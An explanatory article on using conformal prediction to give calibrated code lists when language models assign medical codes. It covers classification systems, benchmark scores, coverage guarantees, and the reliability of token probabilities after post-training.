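# Conformal prediction sets for medical coding with language models: when to return one code, when several, and when to ask a person

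## What is medical code assignment, and why return more than one code?

Medical code assignment, or medical coding, is choosing the entry in a standard classification that matches a drug name, diagnosis, procedure or cause of death. For example, when a doctor writes "hypertensive heart disease, no heart failure", a coder records I11.9. Codes make it possible to count cases of the same disease even when hospitals describe it in different words. People still do most of this work. In Scotland a coder handles about 60 cases a day, at seven or eight minutes each, according to *Symphony for Medical Coding*, a study by the company Corti of its own coding product.

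Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also assign codes. They usually return a code without indicating whether it is a sound assignment or a guess. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that instead returns a list of possible codes, long enough to contain the right one at a rate the user chooses in advance. A list of one code may need no further attention, but a list of six probably needs a person to review it.

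### What the codes are for

Insurers in the United States pay hospitals and doctors by code, so a wrong code can make a payment too high or too low. In Medicare Advantage, the part of the federal Medicare programme that private insurers run, plans also receive more money for members with more serious recorded diagnoses. Federal auditors found that two of these plans had frequently exaggerated their members' health needs and received almost $180 million in overpayments over two years as a result, as Parduhn reported in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (2026).

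The total effect of coding errors on payments is unclear. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, cites an estimate of $56.7 billion in improper Medicare payments for fiscal 2025, but that figure covers every kind of failure to meet the payment rules, including underpayments and payments with too little paperwork. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, warns in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) against reading it as a measure of fraud. In Medicare Advantage, the main cause of improper payments was diagnosis data that plans had not backed with enough documentation, according to *Medicare fee-for-service improper payments hit $28.8B* in Becker's Hospital Review.

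Mortality statistics also depend on codes, because statistical offices count deaths by the code of the underlying cause. One miscoded death certificate hardly affects the totals, but the same mistake on thousands of certificates can look like a rise or fall in a disease. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025) make the general point that changes in coding practice, local or global, can distort epidemiological data and the decisions based on them.

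In drug safety, the typical harm is diluted counts. Regulators look for side effects that turn up more often than expected with a given medicine. They count by code, so if coders spread one reaction over several near-synonyms, each count stays small. CIOMS (2018), an international council of medical science organisations, described this risk for clinical trial data and gave the example of "hyperkalaemia" and "blood potassium increased", two related terms that safety documents usually leave unlinked. High overall accuracy can hide the problem. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026), which used a language model to extract side effects from product documents, cautions that some of its terms are only the closest available match and that aggregate accuracy figures do not show this.

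Researchers who pool clinical trials face the same difficulty earlier in the process, because each trial team words its events differently. *CTG-DB* (2026), a project to make the US trial registry searchable across trials, compared spellings to merge entries such as "Nausea G1" and various misspellings into one standard term. For the diseases under study, this method matched only 54% of the distinct phrases. A language model is an obvious choice for matching the rest.

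A wrong code can also harm the patient. *Symphony for Medical Coding* repeats the example of a pilot who may lose their licence because of an incorrect depression code.

### ATC, MedDRA, ICD-10 and CPT

The Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical classification (ATC) covers drugs. It has five levels, and each level adds characters to the code. WHOCC's *Structure and principles*, from the World Health Organization's collaborating centre in Oslo that maintains the system, shows them on the diabetes drug metformin:

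| Level | Code | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1, anatomical main group | A | Alimentary tract and metabolism |
| 2, therapeutic subgroup | A10 | Drugs used in diabetes |
| 3, pharmacological subgroup | A10B | Blood glucose lowering drugs, excluding insulins |
| 4, chemical subgroup | A10BA | Biguanides |
| 5, chemical substance | A10BA02 | Metformin |

The levels let a researcher count all diabetes drugs, or only metformin, from the same data. They also let a researcher measure how far off a wrong code is. A code that is wrong only at the fifth level still names a closely related drug, while a code that is wrong at the first level assigns the drug to a group for a different part of the body.

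MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, covers medical terms in trials and drug safety. It too has five levels, from 27 organ classes at the top to more than 78,000 lowest-level terms in the version used in *Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA®* (Garmann, Samdal and colleagues, 2025). Coders pick a lowest-level term, and analysts usually count by "preferred term", one level up. Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?* gives the example of "queasy", which goes to the preferred term Nausea. Nausea sits under nausea and vomiting symptoms, then gastrointestinal signs and symptoms, then gastrointestinal disorders.

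ICD-10, the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, covers diseases and causes of death. Within the category I11 (hypertensive heart disease), I11.0 means with heart failure and I11.9 means without it. The international version has more than 14,000 categories. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Shing and colleagues, 2025) counts about 72,000 codes valid for billing in ICD-10-CM, the American extension for diagnoses. Most studies of language models for medical coding use this larger version.

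CPT (Current Procedural Terminology) covers procedures that American doctors bill, along with imaging, laboratory panels and the level of service at a visit. Code 71046, for instance, is a chest X-ray with two views. In the records used in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), the 1,500 most common procedures made up 97.3% of all procedure events. Like CPT, the other classifications have many rarely used codes, which cause much of the trouble with automatic coding.

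### One right code or several

In some tasks, each record has exactly one right code. For example, a drug product has one ATC code, and a death has one underlying cause. Other tasks call for several codes per record. A hospital discharge summary lists everything that affected the stay, and a single outpatient note can carry up to 12 diagnosis codes. A safety report may need one code or several. In the Norwegian survey by Garmann and colleagues, a report of itching on the palms, soles and chest without a rash needed one preferred term, Pruritus. Another report, from someone who felt low, moody, tired and worn out after starting a migraine drug, needed five terms.

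If a record has only one right code, a list of four probably contains that code and three wrong ones, whereas a record that needs four codes should have all four on its list. Basic conformal prediction handles records with one right code and needs changes to handle records with several.

Returning several codes is useful because the text sometimes doesn't contain enough information to choose one. Prednisolone, a steroid, has seven ATC codes on the Oslo centre's page (WHO's *Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) Classification* gives eight), because tablets, eye drops, nasal sprays and skin creams have different uses. "Prednisolone eye drops" corresponds to S01BA04, but "prednisolone" alone does not identify a single code, so a system that must return one has to guess. If the system lists the candidates instead, someone who can find out which product the patient took can choose between them.

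Human coders face the same ambiguity and often choose different codes. Garmann and colleagues gave 26 Norwegian drug safety officers 11 real but deliberately ambiguous reports, and only 36% of the answers matched the reference exactly. The most common deviation, in 30% of answers, was replacing one of the terms with another. The coders' difficulty ratings did not correspond to how often they matched the reference, although an earlier study of HIV trials, cited in the same article, found more errors in reports that coders had rated difficult. Coders do better on ordinary records. *Symphony for Medical Coding* cites a 2012 review of 32 studies in which the median accuracy of the primary diagnosis code was 80.3%. Disagreement among coders limits any automatic system, because the codes treated as correct come from them.

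### How well language models assign codes

There are three common ways to use a language model for coding. With prompting, the user gives the model a record and an instruction, and the model writes the codes from what it learned in training. With retrieval followed by selection, a search engine first finds candidate codes in the classification, and the model chooses among them. Fine-tuning trains the model further on records that people have already coded.

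Studies usually measure performance by the F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct codes assigned, FP the number of wrong codes assigned and FN the number of correct codes missed. A perfect system scores 1. Micro-F1 pools these counts over all codes, so common codes dominate it.

*Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) avoided that distortion by grouping codes according to how often they occur in the training data. It tested several systems on 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of American hospital records. The look-up tools in the table gave the model access to the official index, code lists and guidelines.

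| System | Rare codes | Uncommon codes | Common codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, no tools | 0.182 | 0.285 | 0.498 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, look-up tools | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 |
| GPT-5.2, look-up tools | 0.329 | 0.368 | 0.538 |
| CodeSeeker, a fixed sequence of steps using Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 |
| PLM-ICD, a specialist classifier trained on MIMIC-IV | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 |

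CodeSeeker leads on rare codes, but on codes for injuries and their external causes it scored below 0.03 in every band, while Claude Opus 4.6 with look-up tools scored around 0.3. Across the models with tools, between 36% and 56% of submitted codes were correct. Some of the apparent errors come from the reference codes, because MIMIC-IV includes codes for conditions that the note never mentions. Newer models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so the scores probably understate what is possible at the end of 2026.

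Fine-tuning helps small models most. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough for modest hardware, in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* On the full range of MIMIC-IV codes, its best micro-F1 with prompting was 0.03. Training on coded examples raised this to 0.52, and reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for better code lists, raised it to about 0.59. PLM-ICD scored 0.596 on the same test. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports a rise from 0.18 to 0.70 for the much larger Llama 3 70B, but on synthetic notes, which may well be tidier than real ones.

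Many of the remaining errors are near misses. That last model scored 0.86 when only the broad disease category had to match. Near misses happen partly because models turn correct descriptions into slightly wrong codes. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), a model could ask unlimited questions about the descriptions of the right codes but never saw the codes themselves, and this error held it to 0.44 on one set of synthetic notes. Giving the model a list of candidate codes removes this error, since it only has to pick from the list.

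Short texts with one right code are much easier to code. In a 2025 test, De Almeida and colleagues gave 33 models 437 brief clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese and asked them to choose from search results in a primary care classification of about 1,300 categories. The best model, GPT-4.5 preview, reached an F1 of 0.87. Taking the first search result gave 0.80, so search alone accounted for most of the best model's score.

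The evidence for procedures is more limited. *Symphony for Medical Coding* reports F1 scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of 0.42 on CPT codes for outpatient visits and 0.21 for emergency visits, compared with 0.51 and 0.40 for Corti's own product. Corti has an obvious interest in that comparison, and the records are private.

### Confidence, calibration and coverage

At these error rates, a user needs to know which codes are likely to be wrong. A confidence score is a number a system gives each candidate code, with higher numbers for codes it rates as more likely to be correct. In language models, the score often comes from token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigns to pieces of output text, such as the letter of an answer option.

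A model's confidence scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the codes it gives 80% confidence are correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (Ashby, Nguyen and Luo), a review of 106 studies of conformal prediction, explains that language models' scores are often not calibrated, especially after the training that turns the models into assistants.

A prediction set is the list of possible codes returned for one record, and coverage is the share of records whose prediction set contains the right code. To reach a chosen coverage, conformal prediction needs a calibration set, which is a batch of records that people have already coded. It uses these records to set the minimum score a code must have to be included in the prediction set.

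The guarantee holds if old and new records are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the calibration records were shuffled together with new ones, nothing about them should show which were which. A new clinic with different patients can break this condition, and so can a new edition of the codes. MedDRA has two releases a year (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025, *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*).

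Calibrated scores and guaranteed coverage are different things, and having a calibration set does not make the scores calibrated. Suppose a model gives its top code 60% confidence on every record and is right 60% of the time. Its scores for those codes are perfectly calibrated, but a list with only the top code has a coverage of 60%. Another model might always give its top code 99% and be right 70% of the time. Its scores are badly calibrated, but conformal prediction can still reach 90% coverage by using longer lists, because the cut-off depends on where the right codes fell among the scores in the calibration set. The right code also has to be among the candidates. In the injury cases of Yock and colleagues, between 66% and 86% of the missed codes had never come up in any search.

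Coverage is also an average over records. With 90% coverage, about 100 of every 1,000 lists may lack the right code, and the guarantee does not ensure that these errors are spread evenly. They may be concentrated in the lists with a single code, which a hospital would most like to accept without review.

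## How does conformal prediction decide how many codes to return?

The number of codes returned depends on how the model spreads its probability over the candidate codes and on a cut-off that is the same for every record. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a full version of conformal prediction that retrains the model for every possible answer to every new record, which is impractical with a large language model. The commonly used version, split conformal prediction, does not retrain the model and uses a separate calibration set to choose the cut-off.

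### Setting the cut-off

The procedure needs a model that gives each candidate code a probability, and n coded records that played no part in training it. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the recipe for any classification task. For codes, it runs as follows:

1. For each calibration record, find the probability that the model gave to the right code and subtract it from 1. This is the record's score. If the model gave the right code 0.95, the score is 0.05, and if it gave the right code only 0.10, the score is 0.90.
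2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the permitted error rate, alpha, and take the score at rank ceil((n + 1)(1 − alpha)), where "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. This score is the cut-off, q.
4. For a new record, keep every code with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With very few calibration records, the rank in step 3 can be higher than n. No score has that rank, so the method returns every code in the classification. To avoid this, a user needs at least 9 calibration records for an alpha of 0.10, 19 for 0.05 and 99 for 0.01.

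The user also has to choose a model and a prompt before looking at the calibration scores. Trying two models on the calibration set and keeping the better one loses the guarantee, according to an exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues. The model then has to run on new records exactly as it ran on the calibration records. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested mismatched settings using the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on multiple-choice questions. It varied the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and the numerical precision of the model's weights. Coverage was 90% when the settings matched and averaged 61% when they did not.

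In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) applied the four steps to LLaMA-13B, a model long since surpassed. They used the model's probabilities for the answer letters A to D, averaged over ten prompts, in 16 exam subjects. With alpha at 0.10, coverage was close to 90% in every subject. In this test, the sets were longer when the material was harder for the model. They were longest in subjects such as formal logic and college chemistry, where the model was often wrong, and short in marketing, where it did well. Letter probabilities can still be a poor guide, for reasons the next section explains.

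### An example with acetylcysteine

The numbers in this example are invented. The drug acetylcysteine has a different fourth-level ATC code for each of its uses: R05CB for loosening mucus, V03AB for treating paracetamol overdose and S01XA for eye drops.

A hospital has 199 calibration records and sets alpha at 0.10. The rank is 200 × 0.90 = 180, and the 180th score is 0.82, so the method returns every code with a probability of 0.18 or more. One new record lists "acetylcysteine" without a route. The model assigns 0.48 to R05CB, 0.33 to V03AB, 0.12 to S01XA and the remaining 0.07 to other codes, so the method returns R05CB and V03AB. For another record that lists "acetylcysteine eye drops", the model assigns 0.95 to S01XA, and the method returns only that code.

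Other permitted error rates give other lists from the same probabilities:

| Alpha | Rank | Cut-off score | Lowest probability kept | No route recorded | Eye drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 190 | 0.91 | 0.09 | R05CB, V03AB, S01XA | S01XA |
| 0.10 | 180 | 0.82 | 0.18 | R05CB, V03AB | S01XA |
| 0.20 | 160 | 0.55 | 0.45 | R05CB | S01XA |
| 0.30 | 140 | 0.40 | 0.60 | none | S01XA |

At an alpha of 0.20, both records get a single code, although the first is as ambiguous as before. Its list is shorter only because the hospital agreed to accept more errors. Readers therefore need to know the alpha to interpret a single-code set.

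A better model would shorten the lists without this drawback. If it gave the right codes higher probabilities, the calibration scores would fall, and the minimum probability for including a code would rise. That minimum also limits the length of a list, because the probabilities for one record add up to at most 1. With a minimum of 0.18, a list can have at most five codes, and with a minimum above 0.50, it can have at most one.

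### Why the right code is on the list often enough

The list includes the right code for a new record exactly when that code's score is no higher than the cut-off. The chance of this is the chance that a new score falls at or below the 180th lowest of the 199 old ones.

If the records are exchangeable, the new record's score is equally likely to land in any of the 200 positions when it is sorted with the other 199. It therefore has a 180 in 200 chance, or 90%, of being among the lowest 180. In general, the chance is k/(n + 1), where k is the rank from step 3, and rounding up ensures that this is never less than 1 − alpha. The formula includes the "+ 1" because the new record is ranked too. If no two scores are equal, coverage is also at most 1 − alpha + 1/(n + 1), or 90.5% in this example.

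This argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even random numbers would work as scores, although the sets would then be random collections of labels, large enough to reach the target by chance. Good coverage is therefore weak evidence that a system is useful. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), coverage averaged over 100 random splits of the data was within 0.006 of the target in all 24 settings. Yet with Jais at an alpha of 0.10, the set included every answer option for 55% of the English questions and 67% of the Arabic ones. Only 1% of Jais's English sets had a single option, compared with 23% for Qwen, the other model.

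### Empty sets

In the last row of the table, acetylcysteine without a route gets no code. The drug does have a code, so this empty set counts as a miss. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) lists three causes of empty sets: a high permitted error rate, classes that are easy to tell apart, and odd records that fit no class.

Empty sets are therefore common when a model is more accurate than the user requires. Suppose the top code is right for 97% of records and the user asks for 90% coverage. Returning only the top code for every record would give 97% coverage, so coverage can only fall to about 90% if some records get an empty set. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) reports a similar case in a breast cancer dataset with two possible labels. Almost 19% of the sets were empty, none had both labels, and very few of the single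 answers were wrong. The empty sets accounted for most of the permitted errors. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) also notes that if the user permits 20% errors and 20% of the sets are empty, most of the other answers should be right.

The simplest way to reduce empty sets is to lower alpha, since many empty sets are a sign that the user has room to raise coverage. In the acetylcysteine example, lowering alpha from 0.30 to 0.10 replaces the empty set with two plausible codes.

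Another remedy is to put the most probable code into each empty set. This keeps the guarantee because adding a code never removes the right one, as *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains for a system that labels objects in images. Sadinle and colleagues also offer a slower method that gradually lowers the class thresholds, adding as few extra labels as possible, until no set is empty. They prefer it when the user wants to find the ambiguous cases, because it puts several labels in some of the filled sets.

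Filling an empty set with the top code makes it look the same as a set that held one code from the start. At an alpha of 0.30, the record without a route would get only R05CB, with a probability of 0.48, while the eye drops would get a single code with a probability of 0.95. A hospital that accepts single-code sets without review would accept both. It is safer to show the reviewer the most probable codes and note that the set was originally empty.

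A system can also report the alpha at which a record's set becomes empty, called the record's credibility. Low credibility means that even the best code fits badly compared with the correct codes in the calibration set. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* recommends being sceptical of such predictions.

### The cumulative score

With the score used so far, 1 minus the probability of the right code, a code must reach the same minimum probability on easy and hard records. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) argue in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* that this often gives poor coverage for hard records. If a model gives ten codes a probability of 0.10 each, a minimum of 0.18 removes them all, even though the record needs a long list.

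Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets, scores each calibration record by a running total. The system sorts the codes from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities until it has included the right code. The total is the record's score, and the cut-off is again the score at rank ceil((n + 1)(1 − alpha)). For a new record, the system adds up the sorted probabilities in the same way and returns every code up to and including the one that brings the total to the cut-off or past it.

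Suppose the cumulative cut-off in the invented example is 0.92. For acetylcysteine without a route, the totals are 0.48, 0.81 and 0.93, so the third code is the last one in. The two scores then compare as follows at an alpha of 0.10:

| Record | Codes with the simple score | Codes with the cumulative score |
|---|---|---|
| Acetylcysteine, no route | 2 | 3 |
| Acetylcysteine eye drops | 1 | 1 |
| Ten codes at 0.10 each | 0 | 10 |

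Angelopoulos and Bates keep the code that crosses the cut-off to avoid empty sets. Without this rule, the eye drops would get no code, because 0.95 is already above the cut-off of 0.92. Romano and colleagues instead keep or drop that code at random. In their example, three labels have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target is 50%. The set contains the top label five times out of six and is otherwise empty. Randomizing keeps coverage close to the target, but the same record can get different lists on different runs, which would be hard to explain to an auditor.

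Sadinle and colleagues proved that, if the model's probabilities are correct, the simple score gives the smallest average set for a given coverage by keeping every label above one fixed minimum. The cumulative score is designed to give the smallest sets that reach the target coverage for each kind of record separately. Romano and colleagues found that it came close to this in a simulation with ten classes. With probabilities estimated by a standard classifier, its coverage was near 90% even in the worst-covered part of the data, where the simple score fell well short, and its sets were only slightly larger.

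The cumulative score has compared less favourably on set size with language models. *COPU* (2025) tested both scores on text generation with several models at an alpha of 0.10. The simple score came closer to the target coverage, while the cumulative score gave larger sets and more coverage than requested. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* also found that the cumulative score was often more conservative. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the cumulative score's sets as much larger and presents a common correction called RAPS, which discourages long lists by adding a penalty for every label beyond a chosen rank.

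Average set size can be misleading, however, if the aim is to save reviewers' time. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) compared several scores on four-option exam questions, using the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With RAPS, the average set had 2.60 options, and 78% of sets had more than one. A score designed only to produce single answers had almost the same average, 2.63, but 54% of its sets had more than one option. To produce that average, nearly all of those longer sets must have contained all four options. A coder would have fewer records to check, but would get no help from the lists for those records.

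The simple score is the better starting point for a coding department that wants short lists. The department should then check coverage separately for ambiguous records, where this score is weakest.

### What the 90% is an average of

The guarantee is an average over records, so all the errors can fall on one kind of record. In an extreme case adapted from Angelopoulos and Bates, tablets make up 90% of a hospital's drug records and eye drops 10%. The sets could then contain the right code for every tablet record and for none of the eye drop records, and coverage would still be 90%.

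The list of codes depends on what a record says, but the 90% guarantee does not apply to that individual record. Medical writing often blurs this distinction. Vazquez and Facelli (2022), in *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, reviewed 14 clinical papers and recommended the method as a way to attach a level of confidence to each patient's prediction. Jessica's post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, lists this idea of individual uncertainty as the first misconception. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% for every possible record and still give useful sets. Sadinle and colleagues cite a proof that, with continuous data, a method with that guarantee would have to return every label.

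The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. A hospital that drew a different 199 records would get a slightly different cut-off, and therefore a different coverage from then on. Vladimir Vovk, one of the inventors of conformal prediction, worked out how much this matters. If the records are independent and no scores are tied, the long-run coverage for one fixed calibration set follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters are n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1) × alpha, rounded down. The standard deviation is roughly the square root of alpha(1 − alpha)/(n + 2). For an alpha of 0.10, the exact Beta distribution gives these values:

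| Calibration records | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 50 | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | below 0.1% |

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration records for most purposes. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) gives the same advice and calculates that, with this many records, coverage lies between 88% and 92% for about 96% of calibration sets.

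A hospital that checks its system will see more variation than this, because it can only check a limited number of new records. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the exact distribution of measured coverage for a batch of any size. With 1,000 calibration records and 200 new ones, the standard deviation is about 2.3 percentage points. Measured coverage of 87% would be within normal variation, whereas 80% would suggest a problem.

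Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (December 2025) that the variation between calibration sets makes the usual guarantee misleading in medicine. The guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, as papers often advertise, but they write that this is true only on average over many fresh calibration sets. A clinic calibrates once and then uses the result for many patients. They tested this on microscope images of colon tissue with nine tissue types, a 90% coverage target and calibration sets of 10, 50 and 200 images. With 10 images, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. With 200, the shortfall disappeared.

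The result for 10 images is what the Beta distribution predicts, so the experiment reveals no new flaw in the mathematics. With so few images, the cut-off is the highest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85% only if all ten scores come from the lowest 85% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%. The criticism of how people present the guarantee is still fair, because "valid for any sample size" sounds as if a handful of patients is enough for calibration.

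Angelopoulos and colleagues show that running the same procedure with a stricter alpha is enough to give a useful guarantee for a single, fixed calibration set. Kladny and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic when they say that such guarantees become useful only when the set is very large. With 100 records and an alpha of 0.10, the usual rank is 91, and 45% of calibration sets leave the coverage below 90%. Using the 95th score instead reduces this to about 6% but makes the lists longer. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes a similar change to the rank for engineering models with little data. The blog post warns against judging all of conformal prediction by its simplest version, and Kladny and colleagues do exempt several related methods from their critique.

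The stricter alpha works only if the calibration records are independent, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. A thousand drug entries that repeat the same few products may be equivalent to far fewer independent entries. Most coding departments have enough old records to choose a varied sample for a single cut-off. Setting separate cut-offs for individual codes is harder, because a rare code may have only ten records to calibrate on.

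## Can a model's token probabilities be trusted to build the set?

Conformal prediction can reach its target coverage even when token probabilities are inaccurate, but a coder can learn something from the length of the list only if those probabilities are informative. An overconfident model can meet a coverage target while returning either one code for every record or the whole candidate list for every record.

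### Four kinds of confidence score

The simplest method turns coding into a multiple-choice question. The system lists the candidate codes as options A, B, C and so on, then runs the model once to get its probability for each letter as the next token. It rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.

Because of the rescaling, the candidates' probabilities add up to 100% even when the right code is missing from the list. Adding "none of the above" as an option is not an easy remedy. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that it made models less accurate and less well calibrated, and that even their largest model chose it too rarely. More recent models have a similar weakness. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed a key fact from medical exam questions and let the models decline to answer. Human annotators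 thought declining was right for 38 of 49 such questions, but the Qwen models in that test declined on only 5 of those 38.

A second method scores the text of each code or its description. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and a code or drug name may take several. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* gives the usual formula for a label with m tokens:

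score = (log p1 + log p2 + ... + log pm) / m

Here p1 is the probability of the first token, p2 the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. The system then converts the scores back from logarithms and rescales them so they add up to 1 across the candidates.

Dividing by m, the number of tokens, keeps long labels from scoring lower just because they are long, but it can favour them too much. Suppose a one-token label has a probability of 0.40, and the tokens of a four-token label have probabilities of 0.10, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99. The long label's total probability is only about 0.10, but its averaged score corresponds to 0.56, so it ranks above the short label. This can happen with long drug names, where the first few letters often make the rest predictable.

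The third method runs the model several times and counts how often it chooses each code. If 17 of 20 runs return R05CB, that code gets 0.85. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (Yang and Liu, 2025) compared these shares with letter probabilities on six small models and four sets of exam questions, two of them medical. The two measures separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. This is expected, because each sample was a single token drawn at a temperature of 1, so the shares were estimates of the letter probabilities. Sampling can add information when the model writes a longer answer or reasons first, because separate runs can then reach different codes for different reasons.

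Finally, a user can ask the model to state its confidence as a number or in words such as "highly likely". To build a prediction set, the model has to state a number for every candidate, not just its top choice. These numbers also tend to be high whatever the question. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a median stated confidence between 0.80 and 1.00 for every combination of model and task. Larger models were better calibrated only because their accuracy rose towards that fixed level.

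| Score | What it needs | Runs per record |
|---|---|---|
| Option letter | Probabilities of all the letters | 1 |
| Written-out code | Probability of every token in every candidate | 1 per candidate |
| Share of samples | Only the model's answers | Often 10 to 20 |
| Stated confidence | Only the model's answers | 1 or 2 |

### Access to token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model such as Llama or Qwen on their own hardware can read every token probability, but the company that sells access to a closed model decides which ones, if any, users can see.

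Machcha and colleagues obtained letter scores for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which returned probabilities for only the most likely next tokens. A letter outside that list has no score. They left OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of the study because the company does not provide token probabilities for them. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) describes the probabilities as unavailable for the OpenAI models in its tests, even though they included GPT-4.1. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026.

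A hospital should check the provider's current documentation to see whether the exact model it plans to use provides letter probabilities. If it doesn't, the hospital can still use sampling or stated confidence. The hospital should also find out how long the provider will keep that model in service, because a replacement will need a new cut-off.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. A model that always gives a confidence of 0.99 and is right 85% of the time has an expected calibration error of 0.14.

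Early results were encouraging. Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. On a wide range of multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the largest models gave to answer letters closely matched how often those answers were correct. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. The prompt had to list the options, because otherwise a model could split its probability among different wordings of the same answer. Kumar and colleagues later found average calibration errors of only 1% to 7% across subjects for LLaMA-13B, another model without chat training, though the error at particular confidence levels was often much larger.

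Most people use models that have had further training, called post-training, to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. One common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the preferred answer, so the model learns to put most of its probability on that answer, even if several are plausible. Kadavath's team saw this in their own chat model, whose probabilities were badly miscalibrated.

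In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested whether the confidence such models state is a better signal than the models' own probabilities. They asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, questions on trivia, science and common misconceptions. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated, particularly when the model had to list several guesses. For GPT-4 on science questions, the calibration error was 0.219 with the model's probabilities and 0.056 when it listed four guesses with a probability for each. On questions about misconceptions, the error fell from 0.445 to 0.198, which is still large.

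Tian and colleagues could not read token probabilities for most of the models, so they estimated them from ten samples per question. People often cite this result as evidence against token probabilities, but it mainly compares stated confidence with agreement among samples. More direct evidence comes from their check on Llama 2 70B, where training on human feedback generally worsened the calibration of the token probabilities.

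Newer work also suggests that post-training often makes calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers train for accuracy and rarely measure calibration, and that most tests reward guessing because they score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. It also cites a finding that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented by the user. A system that asks a model to check a code might therefore get a less inflated confidence estimate by presenting the code as someone else's suggestion.

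The chat format can also make the measurement unreliable. Chat models often begin with a word such as "Certainly", and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that their first-token probabilities match their accuracy poorly. A system that uses the probabilities of answer letters must read them where the model gives the letter.

Sampling does not avoid the effects of post-training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to produce answers in set proportions and measured how much of the probability was misplaced. For the open model OLMo 2, this share rose at every stage of post-training, from 24% beforehand to 44% at the end. The task is artificial, but the result suggests that when 20 samples give the same code, the agreement may reflect the model's training more than the clarity of the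 record.

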